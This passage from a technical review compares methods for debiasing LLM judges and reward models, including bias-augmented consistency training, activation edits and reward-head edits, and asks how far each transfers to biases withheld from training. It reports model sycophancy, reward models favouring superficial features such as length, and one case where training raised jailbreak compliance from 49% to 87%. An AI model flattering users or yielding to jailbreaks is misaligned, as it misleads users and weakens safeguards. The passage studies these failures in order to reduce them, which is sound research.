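| Hindsight | Examples in which every good bet happens to win | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Irrelevant fact | Trivia about one of the options | 14 | 12 | 6 |
| Position | Two answers to compare, shown in both orders | 51 | 48 | 49 |

Summed over the eight withheld biases, the rates are 337 for the original model, 298 for the control and 212 for BCT. The control reduces the total by 12%, about a third of BCT's 37% reduction. Nobody trained a version of the model on each withheld bias, so a transfer ratio can't be calculated without an in-family gain to compare with.

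The 37% also depends on what counts as a separate family. Chua and colleagues themselves class "Are you sure?" as sycophancy, like the trained cue. Without it, the reduction is 32%, against 10% for the control. The post hoc and wrong-example prompts are close to the trained cue too, because they contain text presenting a particular answer as correct. Without those as well, the reduction is 27%, against 9% for the control:

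$$1-\frac{212}{337} = 37\%, \qquad 1-\frac{195}{287} = 32\%, \qquad 1-\frac{160}{218} = 27\%.$$

More than half of the final 27% comes from the black squares. Some transfer remains under the stricter grouping, but it is smaller and less evenly spread than one would expect from the headline figure.

Position bias barely changed, with a ratio of 0.95 after BCT and 0.94 for the control. Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT teaches a model to ignore biasing text, and the order of two answers isn't text. The weak result for wrong arguments may have a different cause, since the model can copy flawed reasoning steps from the prompt instead of only adopting the suggested answer. The position bias test was also the only one in which the model acted as a judge, choosing the better of two responses. The other seven tests used questions with right and wrong answers, so they are only indirect evidence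 about judges.

BCT also didn't make the model's answers more consistent across rewordings of a question. The researchers wrote ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and measured the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if every paraphrase gets the same answer. Entropy was 1.01 bits for the original model and 1.10 for both BCT and the control. Reducing it should be possible, because GPT-4 scored 0.76.

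Transfer depended on how varied the training cue was. Training with one wording of the suggestion instead of many raised the ratio on withheld biases from 0.63 to 0.80, eliminating nearly half of the reduction. Cutting the number of BCT examples from 10,000 to 2,000 raised the ratio only to 0.66. A developer who compares folds should therefore use a similar number of wordings for each family, or a family with more varied training data may appear to transfer better.

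### Later consistency training

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner et al., 2025) applied BCT to Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which trains the model's internal activations on a prompt with a cue to match those on the same prompt without it. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally well. Both the training and the sycophancy test used answers suggested by a user, so the results measure generalization to new questions but not to new biases.

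*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of consistency training on five open models. On "held-out" biases, whose types the main text doesn't list, BCT left 78% of the original biased reasoning, ACT left 4%, and two new methods that match other internal states left 19% and about 2%. BCT also left 95% of the bias from the user suggestions it had trained on, so its weak held-out result may not reflect a failure to transfer. The training may have been too light to have much effect, since it used 4,000 prompts, a low learning rate and small add-on weights.

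The methods that did best on that set had much less effect on another test of sycophancy, which describes a user's views and then asks for an opinion. Before training, the models sided with the user 90% of the time, where 50% would mean no sycophancy. After training, the average was 78% for BCT and 80% to 84% for the other methods. BCT's average was lower because one model fell to 46%, while the other four stayed above 82%. Chua and colleagues had decided against this type of test because GPT-3.5 often explained that it was answering from the user's point of view.

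Gautam and colleagues also tested transfer between quite different failures in Gemma-3-27B. BCT on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, reportedly reduced the model's biased reasoning to 42% of its original level. That figure needs confirming because the same table gives a ratio of 0.04 for a model trained on sycophancy, while the detailed results show a fall from 26.7% to 3.9%, which is a ratio of 0.15.

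In other cases, transfer was harmful. Training the model to stay calm after repeated rejection raised its compliance with jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that transfer helps when two problems need the same correction and hurts when they need opposite ones. Bias families could conflict in the same way. For example, training a judge to ignore what a user says could make it worse at following a user's legitimate instructions.

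Evidence from models' activations also suggests that transfer will vary. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied seven of the nine BCT biases in models from five families. For each bias, they defined a direction as the difference between a model's average activations when it gave in to the cue and when it resisted. Subtracting the direction corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the bias had caused, compared with under 5% for a random direction.

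The directions for different biases overlapped most in Qwen and less in Gemma and Mistral, while in Llama and OLMo the overlap wasn't statistically significant. In Llama, the directions for two similar biases, a suggested answer and a wrong answer in the model's own turn, were partly opposite. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) likewise reports that different judge biases leave distinct patterns in a model's activations. A result on one model may therefore not predict transfer in another well.

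### Training with uninformative cues

Epistemic Independence Training (EIT) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's answer independent of a cue. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang and colleagues trained a model this way using only bandwagon cues, such as a claim that 90% of people prefer option B. The cue pointed to the right answer in half of the examples and the wrong answer in the other half, so following it gave no advantage.

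The reward was 1 point for a correct answer, plus a small amount for using the required format. When the cue was wrong, the model gained another 0.5 for answering correctly and lost 0.5 for following the cue. When the cue was right, a wrong answer cost 0.3 and a right one earned no bonus. Every question had two options. A model that didn't know the answer would therefore average

$$\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-0.5)=0.25 \ \text{ by following the cue, and } \ \tfrac12(1.5)+\tfrac12(-0.3)=0.60 \ \text{ by opposing it.}$$

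The cue carries no information about the answer, but the reward favours going against it. The trained model still did not become generally contrary, since its accuracy was 91.9% with a correct bandwagon cue and 84.4% with no cue. The balanced examples probably helped. In a version trained only on wrong cues, the share of answers that stayed the same when the researchers added a correct cue fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

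Wang and colleagues tested the main model, Qwen3-4B, on 432 questions from subjects absent from training. They measured robustness as the share of answers that stayed the same when they added a cue. With wrong cues, robustness rose from 63.6% to 80.0% on the trained bandwagon bias, from 68.5% to 72.9% on authority, and from 40.6% to 79.7% on distraction, where the cue is irrelevant information. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern to an independence from cues that transfers across biases and that supervised fine-tuning does not teach.

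The comparison methods also transferred well. On distraction, robustness reached 71.1% with supervised fine-tuning, 77.1% with GroupDRO and 78.5% with invariant risk minimisation (IRM). GroupDRO trains a model to do well on whichever group of examples it currently handles worst. Both GroupDRO and IRM need labels showing which examples contain a cue. On authority, IRM did best, at 74.7%, but its lead over EIT may be chance, since three EIT runs gave a 95% interval from 69.7% to 77.7%.

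Robustness also counts answers that stay wrong, and it penalises changes from wrong to right. The published figures can be converted to BSR, which avoids both problems. With two options, every changed answer goes either from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If $A_0$ is accuracy without a cue, $A_1$ accuracy with a wrong cue and $R$ robustness, then

$$\text{BSR} = \frac{(1-R)+(A_0-A_1)}{2A_0}.$$

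This assumes that the model gave a usable answer every time. The results for wrong cues are:

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy without a cue (%) | Bandwagon BSR, trained (%) | Authority BSR, withheld (%) | Distraction BSR, withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.0 | 28.1 | 23.0 | 58.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 18.5 |
| GroupDRO | 81.9 | 17.9 | 20.6 | 12.3 |
| IRM | 82.3 | 15.7 | 17.8 | 11.6 |
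| EIT | 84.4 | 12.5 | 21.3 | 11.7 |

EIT clearly leads only on the bias it was trained on. On the withheld biases, IRM matches EIT for distraction and does better for authority. EIT's rise in robustness on authority reflects little improvement, because it came from fewer wrong answers becoming right. The share of all questions going from right to wrong was 17.7% before training and 18.0% after.

All four methods also raised accuracy on questions without a cue by 5 to 7 points. Some of the gain on unfamiliar cues may come from this improvement, because cues should change fewer answers when a model is better at the questions. None of the reported ablations trained a model on the same questions without cues, which would have measured this effect.

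A separate experiment suggests that EIT may even have made the model more dependent on authority. When Wang and colleagues added endorsements of the correct answer, the original model's accuracy rose by 7.3 points and the EIT model's by 12.7. They present this as evidence that EIT doesn't make a model reject legitimate expertise. But they define independence as giving the same answers with and without the cue, so an endorsement shouldn't change an independent model's accuracy.

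#### The distraction result

The distraction result is the strongest evidence of transfer, but its baseline is doubtful. If the figures are right, remarks such as "The person collects vintage stamps as a hobby" changed the original model's answer 59% of the time. Yet the same model kept 91.4% of its answers on the ten-option version of MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that supplied the questions. It kept 96.2% on medical questions and 90.5% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

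The original model's four distraction figures are also almost identical in the validation and test results (78.8%, 45.9%, about 62% and 40.6%), although the two sets cover different subjects and the model's accuracy without a cue differs by 11 points between them. A copying error would explain this. It is unclear how these remarks can be "wrong" cues, since the published examples don't point to either option.

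The placement of the cues could also explain the transfer. The bandwagon and distraction cues both come after the options, whereas the authority cue is attached to one of them. The model improved a lot on distraction and little on authority, as it would if it had learned to discount whatever follows the options. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this confound and cite the 4.4-point gain in robustness on authority as evidence against it, but that gain looks weak given the BSR figures. A better test would put each type of cue in every position.

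#### Position and other models

EIT did not remove position bias. When the correct answer came second, robustness fell from 38.6% to 36.4%. These percentages match 17 and 16 answers out of 44, so the drop may come from a single answer. When the correct answer came first, robustness rose from 66.6% to 84.1%. The bias is clearer in the trained model's accuracy, which was 90.4% when the correct answer came first and 40.9% when it came second, a slightly wider gap than before training.

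Supervised fine-tuning appears to do much better here, with 75.0% accuracy in both positions. But its results are identical for the two positions in every comparison, including those with a smaller model, so they may be averages.

The best evidence that EIT transfers comes from other tests in which authority bias was larger. By the same conversion, Qwen3-4B's authority BSR fell from 76% to 53% on HellaSwag after training, and Llama-3.2-3B's fell from 89% to 51% on the original benchmark. Training on bandwagon claims therefore seems to protect against some appeals to authority. These tests didn't include supervised fine-tuning, GroupDRO or IRM, so they can't show whether EIT transfers better than simpler training.

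### Asking judges to check themselves

*The Judge Can Debias Itself*, from October 2026, tests two ways of debiasing a judge without training it. One names and describes the bias in a warning added to the judge's instructions. The other asks the judge to check its first verdict for bias and then decide again. The researchers tried both on Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B, using up to 500 examples for each of seven biases.

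The second pass improved 20 of the 21 combinations of judge and bias when it named the bias. The warning improved 13 and slightly reduced accuracy on formatting for all three judges. The warning did better than the second pass on authority, where the wrong answer cited invented studies. Of the 106 pairs that Claude Opus 4.6 first got wrong, the warning fixed 62 and the second pass fixed 28. In the second pass, the judge often identified a citation as fabricated but still labelled its own verdict unbiased.

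In the experiment more relevant to an unknown bias, the researchers used a second pass to ask Claude Opus 4.6 only whether "any systematic bias" had influenced the verdict. The figures are accuracy, except for position, where they are how often the verdict stayed the same when the answers swapped places.

| Bias | Standard prompt (%) | Warning that names the bias (%) | Second pass that names the bias (%) | Second pass that names none (%) |
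|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 94.0 | 95.2 | 98.6 | 94.8 |
| Position | 87.4 | 85.6 | 92.6 | 93.2 |
| Bandwagon | 95.4 | 96.8 | 97.4 | 95.4 |
| Sentiment | 86.4 | 90.8 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Authority | 78.8 | 90.6 | 84.4 | 80.8 |
| Confidence | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.4 | 99.2 |
| Formatting | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 97.4 |
| Mean | 91.2 | 93.5 | 94.4 | 93.0 |

The researchers say the general second pass is nearly as effective as the specific one. On average, the general pass gained 1.8 points and the specific pass gained 3.1, a ratio of 0.56. But about three quarters of the general pass's gain came from position and sentiment. For the other five biases together, the ratio is only 0.21. On length, the general pass gained 0.8 points and the specific pass gained 4.6.

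This resembles a transfer ratio for a method that names no family, with two differences. Claude had almost certainly read about all seven biases, so they were familiar to it even when unnamed. Some of the gain may also come from giving the judge a second pass. A second pass that asked the judge to check its answer, without mentioning bias, would have been a useful control.

The study also tested RBD-8B, an external detector trained on position, length, bandwagon and sentiment biases, on the withheld biases of authority, confidence and formatting. Its feedback made the judges' verdicts worse in five of nine cases. All three judges improved on authority, by 2.4 to 10.8 points, but got worse on formatting, by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

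The detector transferred poorly, and it also made all three judges less consistent on position, one of the biases it had trained on. Gemma's consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%. On the other three trained biases, its average gain was 3.6 points, compared with 1.2 on the withheld ones.

Using a different model as the critic may help, but it is hard to choose one when the bias is unknown. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) reports that having another model from the same family check a judge's answers was not enough. A model from another family could do better, but which one worked best depended on the bias.

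### No full rotation so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have tested a debiasing method by withholding each judge bias in turn. The closest is by Gupta and colleagues, who compared every pair of seven biases. However, they compared directions in a model's activations, not the results of debiasing on one set of biases and testing on another. They also left out position, the only judging task in the BCT suite.

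*Debias It Yourself* (2026) reports positive transfer from training on gender bias to other social biases in Llama-3.1-8B. The study covers a wider range of test biases, but it still trains on one bias and tests on the rest, and those biases concern social groups more than the features of an answer.

Results are sparse for the five bias families used for the folds. BCT and EIT withheld position, with little or no benefit, and RBD-8B withheld formatting, with a small loss. None of the three withheld length or self-preference. BCT trained on sycophancy, and the only result for withholding it completely is the uncertain one from jailbreak training.

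Formatting deserves more than one test. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared nine debiasing strategies on five judges. Before debiasing, style bias, mostly a preference for formatted text over plain prose, ranged from 0.10 to 0.76, while position bias was no higher than 0.04.

Researchers could train BCT on seven of the eight biases in its existing suite other than position and test it on the eighth, repeating this until each has been withheld once. Position is harder to include in training because BCT needs a version of each prompt without the bias, and two answers always appear in some order. Researchers could still test position in every fold, or change the method to train the model to give the same verdict in both orders.

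## What withheld biases have shown for scalar reward models

The evidence is less direct for scalar reward models than for judges. BCT and EIT each trained on one named bias and then tested others. Most work on reward models either names no bias or tests a method on the biases it was built for, so it is often unclear whether a test bias was new to the method.

Five studies are close enough to leave-one-bias-out cross-validation to be useful. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, trained a reward model to give a response and its paraphrase similar scores, then tested it on inputs altered in other ways. Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, does not specify any bias to remove, and neither does RRM, the earlier method it is mainly compared with. Zhou and colleagues compared OffsetBias, a more general debiasing dataset, with training data built for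 the biases they tested. Fein and colleagues removed named biases from reward models' activations. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, edited reward models for seven named attributes and tested them on a benchmark that also covers three others.

| Method | Biases used in development | Closest thing to a withheld family |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase training | Wording | Typos, added text, swapped answer formats and similar changes |
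| Crome and RRM | None by name | Every family, in principle |
| OffsetBias data | Superficially attractive wrong answers | Parts of JudgeBiasBench |
| Linear probes | The bias under test | None |
| BiasReducer | Seven named attributes | Authority, sentiment and concreteness |

None of these studies withholds each bias family in turn. Shinoda and colleagues came closer with five versions of CIRM, each leaving out the neurons for one bias, but they measured the omitted bias only in the version that left out length.

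### Training on paraphrases

reWordBench takes response pairs from RewardBench and alters them in 28 ways that shouldn't change which response is better. Some alterations use templates, such as adding ten quotation marks to each end of a text. Others imitate everyday noise, including typos, speech-recognition errors and the effects of translating a text into Spanish and back. The rest target particular subjects, for example by renaming the variables in a program.

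Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models and three generative judges, and all lost accuracy on the altered pairs. The scalar model that did best on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 alterations.

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong solution always puts it under a heading, so the format alone identifies the correct one. Swapping the two formats could reduce a model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

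To make a reward model more consistent, the researchers trained it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y)-s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y))^2\big],$$

where $s$ is the score that response $y$ has in the training data, $\tilde y$ is a paraphrase of it by Llama-3-70B, and $\alpha$ is 10. If the two versions get scores 0.5 points apart, the penalty is 2.5, as much as for missing the correct score by about 1.6 points. The training data came from HelpSteer2, a collection of open-ended conversations.

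The table compares this model with one that had no paraphrases. The last two columns separate the alteration this model trained on from those it didn't.

| Category | Training | Accuracy on original pairs (%) | Accuracy on altered pairs (%) | Drop from paraphrasing (points) | Drop from other alterations (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Standard | 93.6 | 78.3 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Chat | With penalty | 90.5 | 82.6 | 1.4 | 8.3 |
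| Chat Hard | Standard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 6.6 | 17.1 |
| Chat Hard | With penalty | 66.4 | 57.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 |
| Safety | Standard | 84.6 | 75.3 | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| Safety | With penalty | 78.9 | 73.1 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning | Standard | 86.6 | 65.9 | 4.9 | 21.9 |
| Reasoning | With penalty | 84.9 | 69.1 | 5.5 | 16.6 |

The penalised model lost less accuracy to unfamiliar alterations than the standard model in every category, including reasoning, although HelpSteer2 isn't aimed at code or arithmetic. This is evidence of transfer, but the smaller drops overstate it because the penalised model started from a lower accuracy. On Chat Hard, which contains subtler comparisons, its accuracy was 3.6 points higher than the standard model's on altered pairs but 4.2 points lower on the originals. On safety, it was less accurate on both. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on the original pairs partly reflects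 overfitting, which would make accuracy on altered pairs the better guide. By that measure, the method lost 2 points on safety and gained 3 to 4 in the other three categories.

The pattern across the last two columns is also odd. On Chat Hard and reasoning, the model barely improved on paraphrases but improved a lot on other alterations. Perhaps the penalty makes a model less responsive to wording in general, which would also explain its lower accuracy on the original pairs.

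The study includes a control model trained on the same paraphrases as extra examples, without the consistency penalty. It achieved 42% to 52% of the reduction on unfamiliar alterations, depending on the category, and the penalty accounted for the rest.

Most of these alterations change both responses in the same way and favor neither, so they aren't biases in the usual sense. The format swap is an exception, but the main results combine it with the other alterations. Those results therefore show that a reward model can learn to ignore unfamiliar noise, but not whether training on paraphrases would stop it from rewarding padding or flattery.

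The penalised model led to better outputs than the standard one in best-of-64 selection and after fine-tuning on the selected responses, winning up to 59% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B both wrote the paraphrases and judged the comparisons, so some of its preferences may have affected both steps.

### Crome's ties between irrelevant answers

Crome adds two kinds of pairs to ordinary preference data. In the first kind, a language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one real quality, such as factual accuracy.

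For the other kind, Crome pairs two existing answers with a question that neither addresses. Suppose one answer about exercise has 200 words and three headings, and another has 60 words of plain prose. Both are useless as replies to a question about the French Revolution, so Crome labels them a tie. This teaches the reward model not to give higher scores for length or headings alone.

If the two scores differ by $\Delta$, the loss for a tie is

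$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta)+\log\sigma(-\Delta)\big].$$

It is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they are 2 points apart.

The main version of Crome therefore rewrites nothing when it creates a tie. The two answers only happen to differ in length and formatting, but those differences are enough to train a model on both features. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* gives length as an example of a feature that a model should learn to ignore from the ties.

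Crome's filter may strengthen this effect, because it keeps only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is uncertain or wrong. If that model favours long answers, it will make its worst mistakes on ties between a long answer and a short one. The filter would then tend to select examples of whatever biases the model has, without anyone naming them. This is a sensible way to debias a model, but it means length and formatting aren't withheld.

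Two variants create ties by rewriting answers. One gives the rejected answer the same substance as the chosen answer but keeps the rejected answer's style, and the other paraphrases an answer. Both can change length and layout as a side effect, and risk changing quality too. Every variant with ties was more robust than a version without them. The main version did best on RewardBench, while the variant that matched substance did best on reWordBench.

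#### Results against RRM

RRM also adds training pairs without specifying a bias. These pairs compare responses out of context, for example a response to the prompt with one written for a different prompt. The table shows the average accuracy of scalar reward models over RewardBench's four categories, followed by Crome's lead over RRM.

| Base model | Ordinary training (%) | RRM (%) | Crome (%) | Lead overall (points) | Lead on Safety (points) | Lead on Chat Hard (points) |
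|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 79.1 | 83.5 | 85.5 | +2.0 | +10.9 | −3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.7 | 78.2 | 80.8 | +2.6 | +6.5 | −1.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65.5 | 67.0 | 72.5 | +5.5 | +9.9 | +4.3 |

Crome has the best average each time, but much of its lead comes from the safety category. With Gemma-2-9B, RRM is about 1 point ahead on the other three categories combined. Better decisions about harmful requests don't show that a model has become less biased.

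reWordBench gives a more relevant comparison. The Crome team rebuilt it with 23 alterations and tested a version of each method that compares two answers directly instead of scoring them one at a time. In a run where Gemma-3-27B wrote the added pairs, accuracy fell from 80.6% on RewardBench to 60.0% on reWordBench with ordinary training. It fell from 82.5% to 64.7% with RRM, and from 85.2% to 67.9% with Crome. As a share of the starting accuracy, the losses are 26%, 22% and 20%. RRM therefore provides most of the extra robustness, and Crome's higher score on altered pairs comes largely from being more accurate to begin with.

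Crome also did better than RRM in best-of-N selection, with GPT-4 as the judge. It won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 14.1% at N = 4, and won 45.5% and lost 22.0% at N = 32. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* presents the consistent gains as a sign that Crome copes with rare superficial features, which are more likely to turn up among many candidates. If RRM were more vulnerable to those features, Crome should win a larger share of the non-tied comparisons as N rises. That share stayed at about two-thirds throughout, and the gap between wins and losses widened only because ties became less common.

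#### A theoretical argument for unnamed biases

The paper also offers a theoretical reason to expect Crome to work on biases that nobody has listed. In an idealised setting with $k$ real qualities, $\ell$ superficial features and $m$ rewritten pairs, the error in the learned reward depends on $\ell$ only through a term proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(k+\ell)}{m}}.$$

With five real qualities, increasing the number of superficial features from 10 to 1,000 raises this term by only 60%, so a developer wouldn't need many more examples to handle a much longer list of possible biases.

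The proof assumes that rewriting an answer to change one quality leaves its superficial features unchanged. Length breaks this assumption, because making an answer clearer or more complete often changes its length. The ties are meant to handle such features, but the theorem covers only the rewritten pairs. It gives some reason for optimism about superficial features that don't depend on quality, but less about those that do.

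### OffsetBias and data built for the test

The training experiments of Zhou and colleagues show how much difference it makes to know the test biases in advance. They trained Qwen2.5-7B as a scalar reward model with a hinge loss,

$$\max\big(0,\;1-(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r))\big),$$

which falls to zero once the chosen response leads by a full point. The loss was the same in all three of these runs:

| Training data | Accuracy before bias injection (%) | Accuracy after bias injection (%) | BSR (%) |
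|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary preference pairs | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary pairs and OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 |
| Ordinary pairs and data for the tested biases | 75.9 | 77.7 | 14.4 |

OffsetBias lowered BSR by 3.7 points, and the targeted data lowered it by 18.9. The resulting transfer ratio of 0.20 looks low. On Llama-3.1-8B, OffsetBias lowered BSR by a similar amount, from 31.2 to 27.7.

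But the OffsetBias data probably included some of the tested biases, which would make 0.20 too high as an estimate of transfer to new families. The data consists of rejected responses that contain serious errors but have superficially attractive qualities. Zhou and colleagues built their own data in much the same way, except that they chose a specific feature for each response. They place OffsetBias's companion benchmark of six bias types in the superficial quality category, which also includes seven of the nine bias types in their test of scalar models.

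Other differences could make it too low. OffsetBias partly targets mistakes about facts, which Zhou and colleagues class as judgment errors instead of biases. The two datasets may also differ in size, quality and writing style. The BSR is an average over nine types, so it doesn't show whether OffsetBias helped a little with all of them or a lot with a few. For a proper fold, the researchers could remove one bias type from their targeted data, replace it with the same amount of data on the others, and test on the removed type.

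The choice of loss also affects overcorrection. With targeted data, the hinge-trained model was 1.8 points more accurate after bias injection than before. A contrastive loss, which compares the chosen response with all the rejected ones at once, lowered BSR further, to 12.2, but widened that difference to 5.0 points. The model with the lower BSR may therefore penalise attractive features more.

#### What more ordinary data can do

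Better preference data can reduce many biases at once, even when it contains no examples written for them. The benchmark results include two Skywork reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, the newer of which learned from a larger and better curated collection of preferences. Their BSRs were:

| Bias | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 22.2 | 15.5 |
| Formatting ("beauty") | 46.8 | 20.4 |
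| Sycophancy | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Authority | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Assertiveness | 21.6 | 6.3 |
| Sentiment | 14.9 | 4.7 |
| Concreteness | 18.3 | 7.9 |
| Gender | 23.2 | 15.2 |
| Race | 24.0 | 21.1 |
| Overall | 20.6 | 11.4 |

The overall reduction of 9.2 points is well over twice what OffsetBias achieved. The comparison isn't controlled, because the developers tried to remove a preference for long answers and may have changed other things besides the data. Still, the result suggests that a debiasing method should have to beat a model trained on more and better ordinary data. Sycophancy was the only bias that did not improve.

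### Removing a bias from the activations

Fein and colleagues divide biases into those that a simple linear correction can reduce and those that resist it. For each bias, they collect a reward model's final internal states $h$ for texts with the feature and for matching texts without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. The correction then removes some or all of each state's component in that direction:

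$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

At $\alpha = 1$, the component disappears completely.

The correction worked for length, uncertainty and position. Before it was applied, all five reward models preferred a confident wrong answer to the same answer with a hedge, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. The correction reduced the penalty for hedging in every model and significantly reduced the effect of answer position in three of the five.

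Some of these corrections carried over to new data. The researchers found the length direction using school mathematics solutions, then applied it to RewardBench 2, which has a much wider range of prompts. In the older DeBERTa model, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. But the bias was length in both datasets, and every success in the study is an in-family result, because each direction comes from labelled examples of the bias under test.

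#### Side effects

The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. Averaged over the five models, accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before correction, 70.1% after correcting for uncertainty, and 69.3% after correcting for length, for position, or for all three biases together. Fein and colleagues describe these results as non-inferior to the baseline, but they allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

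A test of calibration found larger side effects. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and recorded which label each reward model preferred. In a well-calibrated model, a preference for high confidence should go with getting the question right. Removing the directions for the three labels changed this correlation as follows:

| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength |
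|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| DeBERTa | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

The full correction roughly doubled the correlation in both Skywork-Qwen models but eliminated most of it in the two Llama-based models, where the preference for a confidence label apparently contained useful information. The best correction strength therefore depends on the model. In a rotation, developers would have to choose it without looking at the withheld bias, which makes large gains harder.

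The study doesn't report how correcting for one bias affects another, such as whether removing length bias changes the penalty for hedging. Measuring these effects would take no extra training, since the directions already exist.

#### Best-of-N selection

Fein and colleagues also tested the length correction in best-of-64 selection, because a correction can look good on average without changing which response a system picks. They used 293 prompts to find the direction and 512 different prompts to test it. The average size of the correlation between reward and length within each set of 64 candidates fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The selected responses had a better length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models.

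The test on these open-ended prompts used a new length direction, found from the same kind of data, instead of reusing the one from mathematics. On held-out mathematics questions, the average correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Both tests support using the method to reduce length bias, including on new prompts, but neither involves a new bias.

#### Sycophancy and model style

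The linear correction did not fix sycophancy. The test used only questions that a reward model answered correctly without help, then added a suggestion from the user. The models went along with wrong suggestions between 24% and 63% of the time, and with correct ones between 60% and nearly 100% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems.

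Fein and colleagues also class sensitivity to model style as resistant, because style is entangled with content and its effect may vary by prompt. The evidence is weaker than for sycophancy, consisting mainly of correlations between style and reward.

Without a clear in-family gain on sycophancy, a fold that withholds it can say little about whether a linear method transfers.

### Editing the reward head

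BiasReducer is also a linear correction, but it changes only a reward model's last layer, the "reward head", which turns an internal state $h$ into a score $w^\top h + b$. It covers length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy.

An encoder learns one coordinate $z_a$ for each attribute $a$, using text measurements such as word counts and, for most attributes, rewrites that add or remove the attribute. The covariance between that coordinate and the internal states gives a direction $C_a = \mathrm{Cov}(h, z_a)$. The edited head is

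$$w_a(\lambda) = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C_a}{C_a^\top C_a}\,C_a.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the score no longer covaries with the attribute's coordinate. Liu and colleagues choose the strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary validation pairs by more than 2 points.

The formula also shows when an edit could help with a bias that nobody named. The score's covariance with another attribute $b$ is $w^\top C_b$, and editing for $a$ changes it to

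$$w^\top C_b - \lambda\,\frac{(w^\top C_a)(C_a^\top C_b)}{C_a^\top C_a}.$$

If the directions $C_a$ and $C_b$ are at right angles, a full edit for $a$ leaves the score's covariance with $b$ unchanged. Suppose both directions have length 1 and the score's covariances with $a$ and $b$ are 0.6 and 0.5. A full edit for $a$ then lowers the covariance with $b$ to 0.26 if $C_a^\top C_b$ is 0.4, but raises it to 0.74 if $C_a^\top C_b$ is −0.4.

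#### Naming no bias against naming seven

Liu and colleagues tested five reward models on three benchmarks. RM-Bench-Hard uses pairs in which the better response is plainer. Arena-StyleConflict contains 1,000 pairs in which people preferred the shorter response although the longer one had at least as much formatting. The third benchmark consists of the seven superficial quality types from JudgeBiasBench.

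They compared BiasReducer with two kinds of fine-tuning. One adapted RRM to reward models that were already trained. The other used pairs written to vary the named attributes. Average accuracy was:

| Method | RM-Bench-Hard (%) | Arena-StyleConflict (%) | JudgeBiasBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 52.5 | 32.8 | 67.0 |
| Fine-tuning on named attributes | 54.5 | 37.0 | 70.5 |
| RRM-style fine-tuning | 56.8 | 37.6 | 71.6 |
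| BiasReducer, one edit | 58.7 | 48.5 | 73.0 |
| BiasReducer, up to four edits | 60.8 | 50.8 | 73.9 |

RRM did better than fine-tuning on named attributes in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. All three exceptions involved Mistral-7B. This is encouraging for methods that name no bias, because the benchmarks mostly test attributes that the fine-tuning targeted. But the pairs used for that fine-tuning may have been weak training data. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned for the same time on ordinary pairs, so part of each method's gain may come from further training.

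#### Biases outside the list

BiasReducer has no attribute for authority, sentiment or concreteness, so these three JudgeBiasBench types could have served as a withheld test. They make up 1,139 of the benchmark's 2,380 superficial quality pairs, or 48%. But Liu and colleagues report only a weighted average over all seven types. The average gain of 6.9 points with up to four edits could reflect similar gains on every type, or a gain of about 13 points on the four types that match a named attribute and none on the other three. Publishing a separate score for each type would show whether those three improved.

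The method also uses the test responses, though not the labels showing which response is better. For each dataset, it ranks the attributes by how strongly they are related to the original scores and by how much each edit would change those scores. It chooses attributes separately for each of the seven bias types. In a strict fold, developers wouldn't have even unlabeled examples of the withheld bias.

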